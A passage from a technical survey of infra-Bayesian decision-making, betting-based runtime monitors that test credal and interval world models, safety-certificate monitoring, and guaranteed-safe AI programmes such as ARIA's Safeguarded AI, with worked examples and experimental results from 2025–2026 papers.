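Before the signal, a plan to go left guarantees an expected payoff of 0.25, and a plan to go right guarantees 0.45. But if the robot sees red and considers only what can still happen, left guarantees 0.5 and right only 0.2, so it switches from right to left.

The infra-Bayesian rule avoids this by remembering the payoffs on the branch that didn't occur. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write each member of the set as a pair (m, b). Here m is a probability distribution that may have been scaled down, and b is a fixed amount of payoff. When the agent observes an event L, the pair becomes

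(m restricted to L, b + the expected payoff under m outside L).

After red, A has an offset of 0.5 and B has an offset of 0, and both have half of their probability left. Left is then worth 0.75 under A and 0.25 under B, and right is worth 0.6 under A and 0.45 under B. These are the original values, so the robot still goes right. Finally, the agent rescales the values so that a guaranteed payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 is worth 1. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler described an equivalent rule in 1993.

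### How a hypothesis loses its influence

If an agent has a prior over several hypotheses, the rescaling also changes their weights. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses, one that puts the chance of rain at 0.2 to 0.3 and another that puts it at 0.4 to 0.9. Then it rains. If a dry day would have brought a payoff of 0, the rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by its lower probability of rain, and the second hypothesis ends up with 2/3 of the weight. If a dry day would have brought a payoff of 1, the rule uses the upper probabilities, and the second hypothesis ends up with 3/4.

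An observation refutes a hypothesis if the hypothesis gives it an upper probability of 0. Otherwise the hypothesis loses influence gradually as others predict better. A hypothesis can also lose all its weight without being refuted. For example, if it rains, a dry day would have had a payoff of 0, and the lowest probability the hypothesis allowed for rain was 0, then its worst case is worth 0 whatever the agent does next. The hypothesis therefore no longer affects any decision.

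These weights are therefore a poor substitute for a test of validity. They depend on what the agent could have gained had events gone differently, whereas a bettor's wealth depends only on the forecasts, the bets and the outcomes. No observation can refute the vacuous hypothesis, but it does little harm here. If the worst payoff is possible after every action, the hypothesis gives all actions the same value and so does not affect the choice.

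### Why decisions use the worst case

The simplest reason for using the worst case is that the agent has no probabilities with which to average over a set. A better reason is that it leads to guarantees. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses an action a and receives a reward r. A model M assigns a credal set M(a) to each action, and the environment may pick any distribution from that set, even in response to the agent's past behaviour. The agent's regret after T rounds is

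T · max_a min_{P ∈ M(a)} E_P[r] − the expected total reward.

The first term is what an agent who knew M could guarantee. An agent with low regret for every model on its list earns, on average, at least nearly as much as the best guarantee available under any true model. Optimism about the unknown parts would not guarantee this minimum.

Appel and Kosoy's learner estimates the model by imitating a prediction market, much as Kosoy's forecaster does. For two classes of problems, they prove that total regret after T rounds grows roughly as √T, so with 100 times as many rounds the average regret per round is about a tenth as large. This result gives a rate and a guarantee about actions, both of which the 2017 theorem lacked, but the algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

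Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient algorithm with the same growth rate for a class of linear problems, and show that several small generalisations of that class are NP-hard. A simpler, slower version of their method starts with a narrow guess about which average outcomes are possible, picks the action with the best worst case under that guess, and repeats the action for a block of rounds. If the average outcome falls outside the guess, the learner widens the guess just enough to include it. The learner may never discover the whole true set, because the environment may never use some of it, but missing the unused part does not hurt its performance.

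Worst-case agents assume the worst only about what a hypothesis leaves open, and a prior can give most of its weight to informative hypotheses. This is the reply to the obvious objection that such agents are too timid. The first experiments show that how timid they remain depends on the hypotheses.

### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published a proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian agent for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It represents each set by its corner points, which is enough because the update never creates new corners. As a check, they gave it a single distribution instead of a set, and it behaved identically to an ordinary Bayesian agent in four two-armed bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown chances of a reward.

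In the next experiment, the first arm gave a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities could change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4. Its regret, measured against the better arm, is at most 0.3 a round, compared with 0.5 for always choosing the first arm. Aryal and colleagues' Bayesian agents were each certain of one combination of the lowest or highest probabilities for the two arms, and some chose the first arm. The researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't learn anything in this experiment, since it would stay with the second arm even if the first kept giving more reward.

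They also tried Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 in an opaque box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box, which contains 1. The agent took only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, which is optimal. The agent knew the accuracy and all the payoffs in advance, so this tested its decision rule and not its learning.

The most informative experiment used a bandit with a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The reported regrets imply that this chance was 1 percent per pull and that each run lasted 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent had a prior over which arm was the 0.7 arm, but none over whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents had priors over both. The greedy ones always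 chose the action with the highest expected reward, while those using Thompson sampling drew a hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and acted on it.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Bayesian prior for "risky" | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
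| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesians with a badly wrong prior, but no better than a greedy Bayesian with the right one. The prior had to be very wrong for the infra-Bayesian agent to have this advantage. Once a Bayesian knows which arm has the higher reward apart from the trap, that arm is worth pulling only if 0.7 − 10π > 0.3, or π < 0.04, where π is the probability that the world is risky and 10 is the expected loss per pull from the trap in a risky world. A Bayesian who gave the risky world even a 5 percent chance would have been cautious too.

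In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm almost every time. The percentiles don't show the greedy Bayesian's rare disasters, but even if it lost the full 960 in every risky world, its average regret would be about 11, compared with nearly 40 for the infra-Bayesian agent. Such caution may be worthwhile when a catastrophe is irreversible, but here a catastrophe is a loss of exactly 1,000, and the caution loses more than it prevents.

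Aryal and colleagues note that their agent handles only finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses, that it has no states, and that its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The trap experiment also does not test the theory's main motivation, because the true world was always one of the agent's fully specified possibilities.

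## Monitoring a credal world model while a system runs

The agents in the trap experiment had the true world among their hypotheses, but a working robot may not. Its world model may have been wrong from the start, or the world may have changed since. A monitor watches the running system and raises an alarm when the observations contradict the model. In October 2026, Kurečka and colleagues published a general method for building monitors for credal world models, including interval MDPs.

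### Where the intervals come from

Many interval MDPs come from counting. Suppose a robot has tried to move left from a certain cell 100 times and succeeded 60 times. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of the observed frequency plus or minus

√(ln(2/0.05) / (2 · 100)) ≈ 0.136,

which here is about 0.46 to 0.74. With 400 visits, the margin would be half as large. The 95 percent applies to one cell and one direction. A line of 13 cells has 26 combinations of the two, and if all 26 intervals are to be right at once with 95 percent probability, each needs a margin of about 0.186.

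A monitor can also use such intervals without testing them. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn intervals for systems whose state is visible only through noisy sensors. They give each transition an initial interval, then adjust it according to how often the transition occurs in simulated runs. The monitor reports the highest risk of an accident under any model within the intervals. If the true probabilities lie within them, this figure is never below the best possible estimate from the same observations. But if conditions change, such as when a wind starts to blow, the monitor keeps using the old intervals.

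### The hypothesis under test

Kurečka and colleagues test the intervals themselves. Their null hypothesis is that the model is valid, meaning that the true next-step distribution lies in the model's set after every history that can occur. The agent may choose its actions in any way. A monitor is α-valid if, in every environment that satisfies the hypothesis, the probability that it ever raises an alarm is at most α. If the model gives an observation an upper probability of 0 and the observation occurs, the monitor can raise an alarm at once.

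If learned intervals are jointly right with 95 percent probability, the model has up to a 5 percent chance of being invalid from the start, and an alarm would then be correct. The monitor also has up to a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm. So even if nothing has changed since the data were collected, up to about 10 percent of systems built this way may eventually raise an alarm.

### Why betting is enough

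A betting monitor multiplies together one-step bets and raises an alarm when the bettor's wealth reaches 1/α. Ville's inequality makes it α-valid. Combining the observations in some other way cannot detect errors sooner if the model's sets have finitely many corners, as interval sets do. The main theorem of Kurečka and colleagues shows that, for every α-valid monitor of such a model, there is a betting monitor that raises its first alarm no later on every history the model allows.

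A simple monitor for the windy line waits for 50 moves to the right and raises an alarm if at most three of them failed. The model allows a success rate of at most 0.85, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 4.6 percent. A bettor can imitate this monitor. After each move, the bettor calculates the probability that the 50 moves will end in an alarm, given the results so far and a success rate of 0.85 from then on. The bettor then bets so that the stake always equals this probability divided by 0.05. The stake starts at 0.92, with the remaining 0.08 in cash, and reaches 20 once an alarm is certain. This happens at the 47th success, up to three moves before the monitor finishes counting.

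The general proof also starts from the monitor's alarms. It uses a process that equals 0 before the alarm and 1/α once it sounds. Under a valid model, the alarm has probability at most α, so the process has expected value at most 1 whenever one stops, which makes it an e-process. Because the model is rectangular and its sets are convex, the distributions it allows over whole histories form a fork-convex set. By the theorem of Ramdas and colleagues described earlier, some test supermartingale is therefore never lower than this e-process, and that supermartingale, like every other, is the wealth of some bettor.

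The theorem guarantees that a good betting monitor exists, but it gives no practical way of finding one.

### Designing the bets

Kurečka and colleagues divide the design into four choices. The designer first picks features, which are numbers describing the history and each possible next observation, such as its coordinates or the probability the model gives it. A betting rule with adjustable parameters turns the features into a positive weight for each observation. A construction then turns the weights into a fair bet, and a learning method finds good parameters during the run. The false-alarm guarantee depends only on the construction, so the weights could come from a neural network or even a guess.

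Two constructions turn the weights into payoffs. Scaling treats the weights as relative payoffs and divides them by their upper expectation. The other construction treats them as relative probabilities. It rescales them to sum to 1 to get a guess q, finds the reverse information projection p\* of q onto the model's set, and uses q/p\* as the payoff. For interval models, either construction takes little more work than sorting the possible next observations.

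The difference matters most when the model is right about the current state, because every bet other than a constant payoff of 1 then loses money in the long run. Suppose a move succeeds with probability 0.75, the model allows 0.65 to 0.85, and the weights for success and failure are 0.75 and 0.25. These weights lie in the model's set, so projection leaves them unchanged and the bet pays 1 either way. Scaling the same weights gives a bet that pays 1.11 on success and 0.37 on failure, and repeating it typically loses the bettor about 16 percent of their wealth per move. With scaling, the bettor avoids this loss only if the rule produces equal weights.

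For the betting rule, Kurečka and colleagues use

weight of x = exp(φₓ · θ),

where φₓ is the list of features of observation x and θ is a list of parameters of the same length. All states share the same parameters, so what happens in one cell affects the bets in every other cell with similar features.

The best θ is unknown in advance. Instead of estimating it, the monitor divides its initial wealth among many bettors, each with a different fixed θ, and adds up their wealth. The bettors whose parameters work well soon own most of the total, so the combined bet moves towards theirs. The mixture's log wealth cannot fall far behind that of any single bettor. Let there be d features, none larger than B in absolute value, and let the initial shares follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. Then, for every θ and every sequence of T observations,

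ln W_T ≥ ln W_T(θ) − ‖θ‖²/(2σ²) − d ln(1 + 2BTσ) − d/2,

where W_T is the mixture's wealth and W_T(θ) is that of the bettor with parameters θ. The shortfall, called regret, grows only logarithmically with time. A successful bettor's log wealth grows in proportion to time, so the regret eventually becomes negligible.

This may take a while. If there are two features, B = σ = 1, and θ has length 1, the regret bound is 16.7 after 1,000 steps and 21.3 after 10,000. An alarm at α = 0.05, by comparison, requires a log wealth of only 3.0. The optimality result therefore concerns very small values of α, where the threshold is much higher. It also compares the mixture only with bettors who use the same features and the same kind of rule.

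### The monitor step by step

An exact Gaussian mixture would need infinitely many bettors, so the monitor uses a random sample of them.

1. Before the run, draw K parameter lists from the Gaussian distribution (300 in the experiments) and give each bettor a wealth of 1.
2. At each step, look up the model's intervals for the current history and compute the features of every possible next observation.
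3. For each bettor, compute the weights and turn them into a fair bet.
4. Observe what happens. If the model gave it an upper probability of 0, raise an alarm.
5. Otherwise multiply each bettor's wealth by the payoff of their bet.
6. Raise an alarm if the average wealth of the K bettors is at least 1/α. If not, return to step 2.

The sampling doesn't affect the false-alarm guarantee, but the regret bound covers only the exact mixture. The sampled mixture's log wealth stays within ln 300 ≈ 5.7 of the best sampled bettor's, but the sample may contain no good bettor.

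The time per step depends on how many observations can come next, not on the size of the whole model. The slowest case in the experiments took 6.5 milliseconds per step. The model in that case had only 273 states, but one of them had 125 possible successors.

### Four monitors on the windy line

Kurečka and colleagues compare different features on a windy line of 13 cells, with α = 0.05 and an agent that tries to move left 90 percent of the time. The table shows the average number of steps before an alarm.

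| Basis of the bets | Best fixed parameters | Parameters learned during the run |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities (ideal bettor) | 130 | – |
| Coordinates of the cells | 175 | 350 |
| Score of the model's prediction | 650 | 1,200 |
| Separate estimate for every transition | – | 2,100 |

The transition-wise monitor estimates the success rate separately for each cell and direction. Its bets approach the ideal ones in the long run, but it has to estimate the effect of the same wind 13 times. In this example, the wind exactly offsets the agent's preference for the left, so the agent spends about equal time in every cell. In 2,100 steps, it tries to move left about 145 times from each cell, which is about as many moves as the ideal bettor needs in all the cells together.

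The coordinate-based monitor can represent the wind with a single parameter. If the weight of a neighbouring cell is the model's probability multiplied by exp(θ · coordinate), then θ = 0.5 favours the right-hand neighbour over the left-hand one by a factor of e ≈ 2.7 in every cell. The monitor then predicts that the agent ends up on the right in 48 percent of attempts to go left and 89 percent of attempts to go right. The true figures are 45 and 95 percent.

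A score-based monitor uses only the probability the model gave the outcome. For every move, the model's central estimate gives one neighbour 0.75 and the other 0.25, so the monitor can detect only how often the less likely neighbour occurs. With this agent, the less likely neighbour occurs in 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 41 percent of moves, while the model allows at most 35 percent. The best bet on that discrepancy alone needs about 380 steps. The bets in the table come from the Brier score, which uses the same information less efficiently.

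### Errors that cancel

If the agent tries left and right equally often, the errors in the two directions cancel, so the score-based monitor has no average error to bet on. The less likely neighbour occurs in 25 percent of all moves, exactly as the model predicts.

The Brier score shows the same cancellation. Against a forecast of 0.75, the penalty is 0.0625 for a success and 0.5625 for a failure. The average penalty is 0.2875 for attempts to go left and 0.0875 for attempts to go right. The overall average is 0.1875, the same as if the model were exactly right. More data would not help, because the model correctly predicts the only quantity the monitor uses, despite being wrong about every move.

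The monitor has the same problem as the bettor who placed the same bet on odd and even days. The completeness theorem does not help here, because it compares a monitor with all possible betting monitors, not with those limited to particular features.

### Results in 925 cases

Kurečka and colleagues tested their monitors on 925 combinations of an environment, a distortion and a type of model. The environments were 18 Markov chains from a standard benchmark collection, mostly models of protocols and algorithms, and five windy grids. For the Markov chains, the researchers kept the environment unchanged and either distorted the model in one of nine ways, such as swapping the largest and smallest probability in each state, or left it undistorted as a control. For the grids, the model omitted the wind. Each model had one precise version and four versions with intervals. The researchers ran each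 combination 300 times, with 10,000 steps per run.

The model was valid in 148 of the cases, and in each one every monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below 5 percent. The researchers compared detection in the other cases using the 210,221 runs in which an ideal bettor, who knew the true probabilities, raised an alarm. The mixture monitor used only the model's predicted probabilities as features here.

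| Monitor | Runs without an alarm |
|---|---|
| Mixture of linear bettors | 5.0% |
| Score-based | 15.8% |
| Transition-wise | 21.5% |

These percentages leave out the runs in which even the ideal bettor raised no alarm. The published counts imply that this excludes about 23,000 runs with an invalid model, or 10 percent of all such runs. If those are included, the mixture monitor may have missed up to 14 percent of the runs with an invalid model.

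The mixture monitor raised its alarm earlier than the score-based one in 35 percent of the runs and later in 12 percent. Most of the other runs were ties, presumably because many of the distortions were large enough for any monitor to detect quickly. The transition-wise monitor was competitive when the agent kept returning to the same few states, or when all successors were about equally likely, which matches the monitor's initial estimate.

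The score-based monitor was faster with projection in 77 percent of the runs and slower in 5 percent, although scaling detected more errors overall. The mixture monitor performed almost identically with either construction.

The choice of features mattered a lot in the windy grids. A mixture monitor with access to coordinates detected the wind in nearly twice as many runs as the same kind of monitor without them, three times as many as the score-based monitor, and 5.6 times as many as the transition-wise monitor. When both it and the transition-wise monitor raised an alarm, it was at least ten times faster in more than 70 percent of runs. The comparison somewhat favours the monitor with coordinates, because the wind blew in the same direction everywhere, which is the kind of error coordinates can capture. A designer who doesn't know what kind of error to expect may choose features that miss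 it.

### The monitors it builds on

The score-based approach comes from *Alignment Monitoring* by Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), who had a different aim. They assume that every model is wrong and measure how well it predicts. At each step, their monitor gives an interval for the average expected score so far of a single precise model, and with a chosen probability all of these intervals contain the true value. Users can also give more weight to transitions that matter for safety, or compare two models by the difference in their scores, which often took only a few hundred observations. Kurečka and colleagues adapted this approach to create the scoring bets in the comparisons above, which had to be fair for sets of probabilities.

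Sethi, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data*, do test sets of models. They assume that the data come from a Markov chain with m states that keeps returning to all of them. The test estimates the transition probabilities Q̂ from the data and measures how far they are from the closest member P of the set:

L = min over P of Σₓ Nₓ · D(Q̂ₓ‖Pₓ),

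where Nₓ is the number of departures from state x, and Q̂ₓ and Pₓ are the estimated and hypothetical distributions of the next state. It rejects the set when L reaches

ln(1/α) + (m − 1) Σₓ ln(e(1 + Nₓ/(m − 1))).

The second term accounts for the estimates fitting noise in the data. Sethi and colleagues prove that, in the limit as α goes to zero, no valid test that is certain to detect every alternative can be faster on average than this one. At ordinary values of α, however, the second term makes up most of the threshold. For a chain of 13 states with 100 departures from each, the threshold is about 507, while the threshold for a betting monitor is a log wealth of 3.0. In the experiments of Kurečka and colleagues, this test did not detect the wind in any of the grid runs. For the transition-wise monitor in the tables, they instead used a faster test by Greg Fields and colleagues, which they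 extended from single models to sets.

The slower test has the important advantage that its set of models need not be rectangular. Sethi and colleagues use the test to check whether a sampling algorithm has the right long-run distribution, a condition that links the probabilities in different states.

### Monitoring a safety certificate instead of the model

A safety proof may depend on only one consequence of the model, which a monitor can test directly. A barrier certificate is a function B that gives every state a danger score. The score is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and is not expected to increase from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the score of the starting state, by the same argument as for Ville's inequality. In one example from Cao and colleagues, the state is a number x that should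 stay between −1 and 1, and B(x) = x² is a valid certificate. Starting from 0.4, where the score is 0.16, the system stays safe with probability at least 84 percent.

When the certificate comes from training data, the score may tend to increase. Cao and colleagues therefore bet on increases, with the payoff 1 + λδ described earlier, where δ is the change in the score. They set λ by dividing the sum of recent changes by the sum of their squares, with older changes counting for less, and cap it so the payoff can't become negative. If recent changes add up to a decrease, the monitor doesn't bet.

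With two valid certificates, the alarm rate was at most 0.9 percent from any starting state, below the permitted 5 percent. With two invalid certificates, it exceeded 5 percent from about 80 percent of the starting states. With a simpler monitor, whose wealth is the current score divided by the initial score, it exceeded 5 percent from only about 20 percent of the starting states. In one of the invalid cases, the monitor raised an alarm in 47 percent of runs, although the system stayed safe in all of them.

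Cao and colleagues also used the monitor to stop a simulated robot arm whose controller turns camera images and instructions into movements. They introduced faults such as rotating the arm's commands by 90 degrees. Without the monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. With the monitor stopping the arm after an alarm, that number fell to 19. Many of the remaining exits happened within 35 to 39 steps, too quickly for enough evidence to accumulate. The researchers had lowered the alarm threshold early in each run to speed up detection. By their own formula, this raised the guaranteed bound on the false-alarm probability from 10 to about 27 percent. No alarms occurred in runs without a fault.

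*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider class of certificates, including those that prove that a system will eventually reach a goal. It also describes a case where errors cancel out. In a simulated building that lost 8 percent of its heating power, the certificate's condition failed in about a quarter of the observations but held on average. Three monitors predicted the next change from past changes. The one that weighted all past changes equally and the one that favoured recent changes never raised an alarm in 50 runs. The third, which gave more weight to changes that had started from similar states, raised an alarm in all 50, after a median of about 3,000 observations.

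Monitors can miss a small error even when it is always present. When Giacobbe and colleagues weakened another controller by 5 percent, the condition failed at every step, yet each monitor raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs. When they weakened it by 20 percent, all three monitors raised an alarm in every run.

Giacobbe and colleagues' monitor also handles faults that begin late. A bettor may lose most of its wealth while the system still behaves as promised, and then need a long time to recover when something breaks. The monitor therefore keeps part of the initial wealth in reserve and uses it to start new bettors at regular intervals. The shares have to shrink, because they can't add up to more than 1. Under one of the monitor's schedules, the tenth new bettor receives 0.6 percent of the initial wealth and must multiply it by about 3,300 to raise an alarm alone.

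### What the monitor cannot reach

The method of Kurečka and colleagues requires a finite set of possible observations and actions. Users must first sort continuous sensor readings into bins, and the method misses errors within a bin. Kurečka and colleagues suggest applying it to learned world models that represent the world internally with discrete codes. Certificate monitors avoid the problem by betting on a single number, even when the state is continuous.

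Their model must also be rectangular, so a modeller who knows that a single wind affects both directions cannot include that knowledge in this monitor. To use it, the modeller needs an e-process or a test like that of Sethi and colleagues.

The 5 percent limit on false alarms applies to one run of the monitor. If the monitor restarts with a wealth of 1 every day, a valid model may cause up to five false alarms in 100 days on average. Cao and colleagues point out that one can divide the permitted error among the runs, which raises the threshold for each run.

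A more basic limit is that evidence comes only from the states the system visits and the actions it takes. In Sethi and colleagues' bound on detection time, each state's error is weighted by how often the chain visits that state. Suppose the model is wrong about only one cell, where it gives moves to the right at most a 0.85 probability of success and the true probability is 0.95. The best bettor typically needs 59 such moves to detect the error. If the robot makes one every 1,000 steps, detection takes 59,000 steps, and if it never makes one, the monitor will never find the error.

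## What a tested credal model contributes to a safety guarantee

A monitor can show that a model is wrong, but someone who wants to deploy a system usually needs assurance that the probability of serious harm is below some figure. Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of research programmes that try to prove such bounds. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the family and compared it with the history of civil engineering. It reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

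### World model, specification and verifier

One approach to guaranteeing safety adds three components to an AI system, which can itself remain a black box. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, for example that a car may injure someone on at most 1 trip in 10,000. A verifier establishes that the system meets the specification in the world model, ideally with a proof that a short, simple program can check.

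In the formal version, the world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. According to a footnote, this set may be a credal set. The specification assigns a number φ(π, m) between 0 and 1 to each policy π, and the verifier computes or estimates this number. For a limit on harm, the natural choice for φ is the upper probability of harm over all the processes the model allows.

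These sets depend on a state that the agent may not fully observe, while the sets of a credal world model depend on the history of observations and actions. The difference affects testing, because data can contradict only what a model implies about observations.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Level 1 is a black-box simulator, and level 4 is a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 has no world model, so the specification must hold in every possible world, which is equivalent to using the vacuous forecast. Level 5 is enough for a specification about a program's own inputs and outputs, such as never sending a motor more than a certain voltage, but it can't show that the motor won't hurt anyone.

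### Where the sets come in

Most AI systems deal with people, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable. They suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to prove safety for all of them. A model of a pedestrian might allow any movement up to 10 metres per second, without assigning probabilities. One faster pedestrian would refute it. If the car is safe only because people rarely step into the road without looking, the model needs an upper probability for that behaviour, and refuting that bound takes many encounters.

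The largest effort to build such models is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), calls for a single modelling language that handles both Bayesian uncertainty, which has probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which does not, because some spaces of possibilities have no natural probabilities. A proposed solution uses convex sets of distributions whose probabilities may sum to less than 1, with the shortfall representing processes that never finish. Dalrymple notes that the founders of infra-Bayesianism independently arrived at much the same structure.

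The thesis also calls for software that compares incoming data with the model while the system runs, and especially with the claims about the environment that the safety proof uses. If a check fails, the system should switch to a backup policy that performs worse but is safe in a wider range of situations. Existing monitors cover only part of this, because the language is meant to describe continuous and even infinite-dimensional systems, whereas the general method for monitoring credal world models requires a finite set of observations.

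Some of the desired specifications contain claims that no monitor can check. One specification in the thesis limits the probability that an AI controller harms a person who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. Suppose 10 percent of patients come to harm when an AI controls a treatment, and 10 percent when it doesn't. The AI may have harmed nobody who would otherwise have been fine, or it may have harmed 10 percent and saved a different 10 percent. Even a randomised trial can't distinguish these cases, since each patient is treated only one way. The model must either give this probability the whole interval from 0 to 0.10 or rely on an assumption that data can't test.

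### The programme in 2026

The programme's aims have shifted since 2024. ARIA cancelled an £18 million machine-learning project in late 2025 and moved the money to the modelling and proof tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon acquire many of the needed skills. ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency also dropped a planned funding call for systems that control physical processes. The programme's applications now focus on cybersecurity, with eight new projects sharing £22 million.

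Nora Ammann has taken over as programme director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. In the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann still calls for a framework that covers both kinds of uncertainty, and she lists "imprecise probabilistic models" among the systems that the tools should eventually cover. Checking observations against the model also remains a goal. But the first demonstrations involve proofs about software, which depend mainly on what the code means and how the hardware behaves, so they may provide little evidence about credal models of physical or social environments. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

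### Programs with unknown probabilities

Some of the theoretical work funded by the programme deals directly with credal sets. Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*, present a small programming language with two kinds of coin. An ordinary coin has a known probability of heads, while a Knightian coin has a name and an unknown probability, anywhere from 0 to 1. A program expresses the interval from 0.6 to 0.9 by using a Knightian coin to choose between an ordinary 0.6 coin and an ordinary 0.9 coin. In one example, a robot needs two successful moves to reach its goal, and each move succeeds with a probability in this interval. The program calculates that the robot arrives after two moves with a probability between 0.36 and 0.81.

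Coins with the same name share one unknown probability, while the probabilities of coins with different names can vary independently. In the earlier example of two tosses, each with a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, giving each toss its own name means that the results differ with a probability of at most 0.52. To let the second chance depend on the first result, a modeller must use one name for the second toss after heads and another after tails, which raises the upper probability of different results to 0.60.

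A monitor that bets on one toss at a time can't distinguish these two programs, so a safety proof that relies on the 0.52 figure assumes something the monitor doesn't test.

The language also shows how hard the verifier's task can be. Its exact method tries every combination of extreme values for the unknowns, which is about a billion combinations for 30 unknowns. Liell-Cock and Staton cite a proof that computing exact bounds is #P-hard in general, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. They offer two faster methods. One searches for the worst case step by step, but a safety proof can't use it because it may miss the worst case and report too low a risk. The other carries intervals through the whole calculation. A safety proof can use this method because its final range always contains the true one, though it can be far too wide. In one example, the expected score is exactly 0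 whatever the unknown probability is, yet the method reports a range from −5 to 5.

### The argument, premise by premise

With a credal world model, the argument for safety has two premises.

1. After every history that can occur, the true next-step distribution lies in the model's set.
2. Under every process that the model allows, the probability of harm is at most β.

The true process is then one of those covered by the second premise, so the true probability of harm is at most β. (The argument also takes for granted that the specification covers the harms people care about, and that the deployed system is the one that the verifier examined. Testing the model's forecasts supports neither assumption.)

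The tests bear on different parts of the safety argument. The first premise is validity. Dalrymple and colleagues set a similar requirement, that the world model cover all effects relevant to the specification and err on the side of including too much.

| Method | What it addresses | What a good result provides |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration test on held-out data | Premise 1, averaged over groups of inputs | No contradiction found among similar inputs |
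| Confidence set estimated from data | Premise 1 | A stated probability that the procedure captures the truth, if the sampling assumptions hold |
| Betting monitor | Premise 1, along the histories visited | No strong contradiction so far |
| Certificate monitor | One consequence of the model that the proof uses | No strong contradiction so far |
| Scoring rule | Neither premise directly | A reason to prefer one model to another |
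| Proof checker | Premise 2 | A proof relative to the model |
| Direct trials of the system | The conclusion | An upper bound on the harm rate under the trial conditions |

Scoring rules help indirectly if they favour narrower sets, because the second premise is easier to prove for those sets. An alarm from a monitor undermines the first premise and therefore the proof, but the system may still be safe.

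### Adding the chance that the set is wrong

If the sets come from data, they may miss the truth. Suppose the estimation procedure captures all the true distributions with probability at least 1 − δ. Counting both the luck of the data and the later behaviour of the system,

P(harm) ≤ P(the sets miss the truth) + P(harm, and the sets contain the truth) ≤ δ + β.

With the customary 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05) and a proved bound β of 1 in 10,000, the total is 0.0501, or about 1 in 20. Nearly all of this comes from δ, so making β smaller would hardly help. The total is a worst case, since a set that misses the truth slightly may do no harm. But a developer who wants to state a risk of 1 in 10,000 must make δ small too, for instance by setting δ and β to 1 in 20,000 each.

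In theory, much higher confidence takes relatively few extra visits. In the earlier example with Hoeffding's inequality, 100 visits to a cell gave a margin of 0.136 at 95 percent confidence. The same margin at 99.995 percent confidence takes about 287 visits. But the inequality assumes that the attempts are independent and made under constant conditions, and few people could be 99.995 percent sure of that.

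The absence of alarms from a monitor doesn't give a value for δ. The monitor's α limits the probability of an alarm if the model is valid, whereas δ concerns the probability that the model is invalid. Estimating that probability also requires knowing how common invalid models are and how often the monitor catches them, and the monitor measures neither. Suppose 10 percent of the models that a company tests are invalid. If the monitor catches 80 percent of these and raises false alarms for 5 percent of the valid ones, about 2 percent of the models that pass are invalid. If all the errors concern states that the system never visits during the test, the monitor can't detect them, and about 10 percent of the models that pass are invalid.

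We can get such a number from betting by testing many candidate models and keeping all those that survive. If the true model is one of the candidates, it survives with probability at least 1 − α, so we can set δ = α. The proof must then cover every surviving model, not only the one the developer favoured at the start.

### When harm is rare

Suppose a proof puts the probability of harm at no more than 1 in 10,000 per trip, but the true probability is higher. The table shows how long the best bettor, who knows the true rate, typically needs to reach a wealth of 20 by betting on whether each trip ends in harm.

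| True rate of harm | Trips needed | Expected harms by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 83 | 1 |
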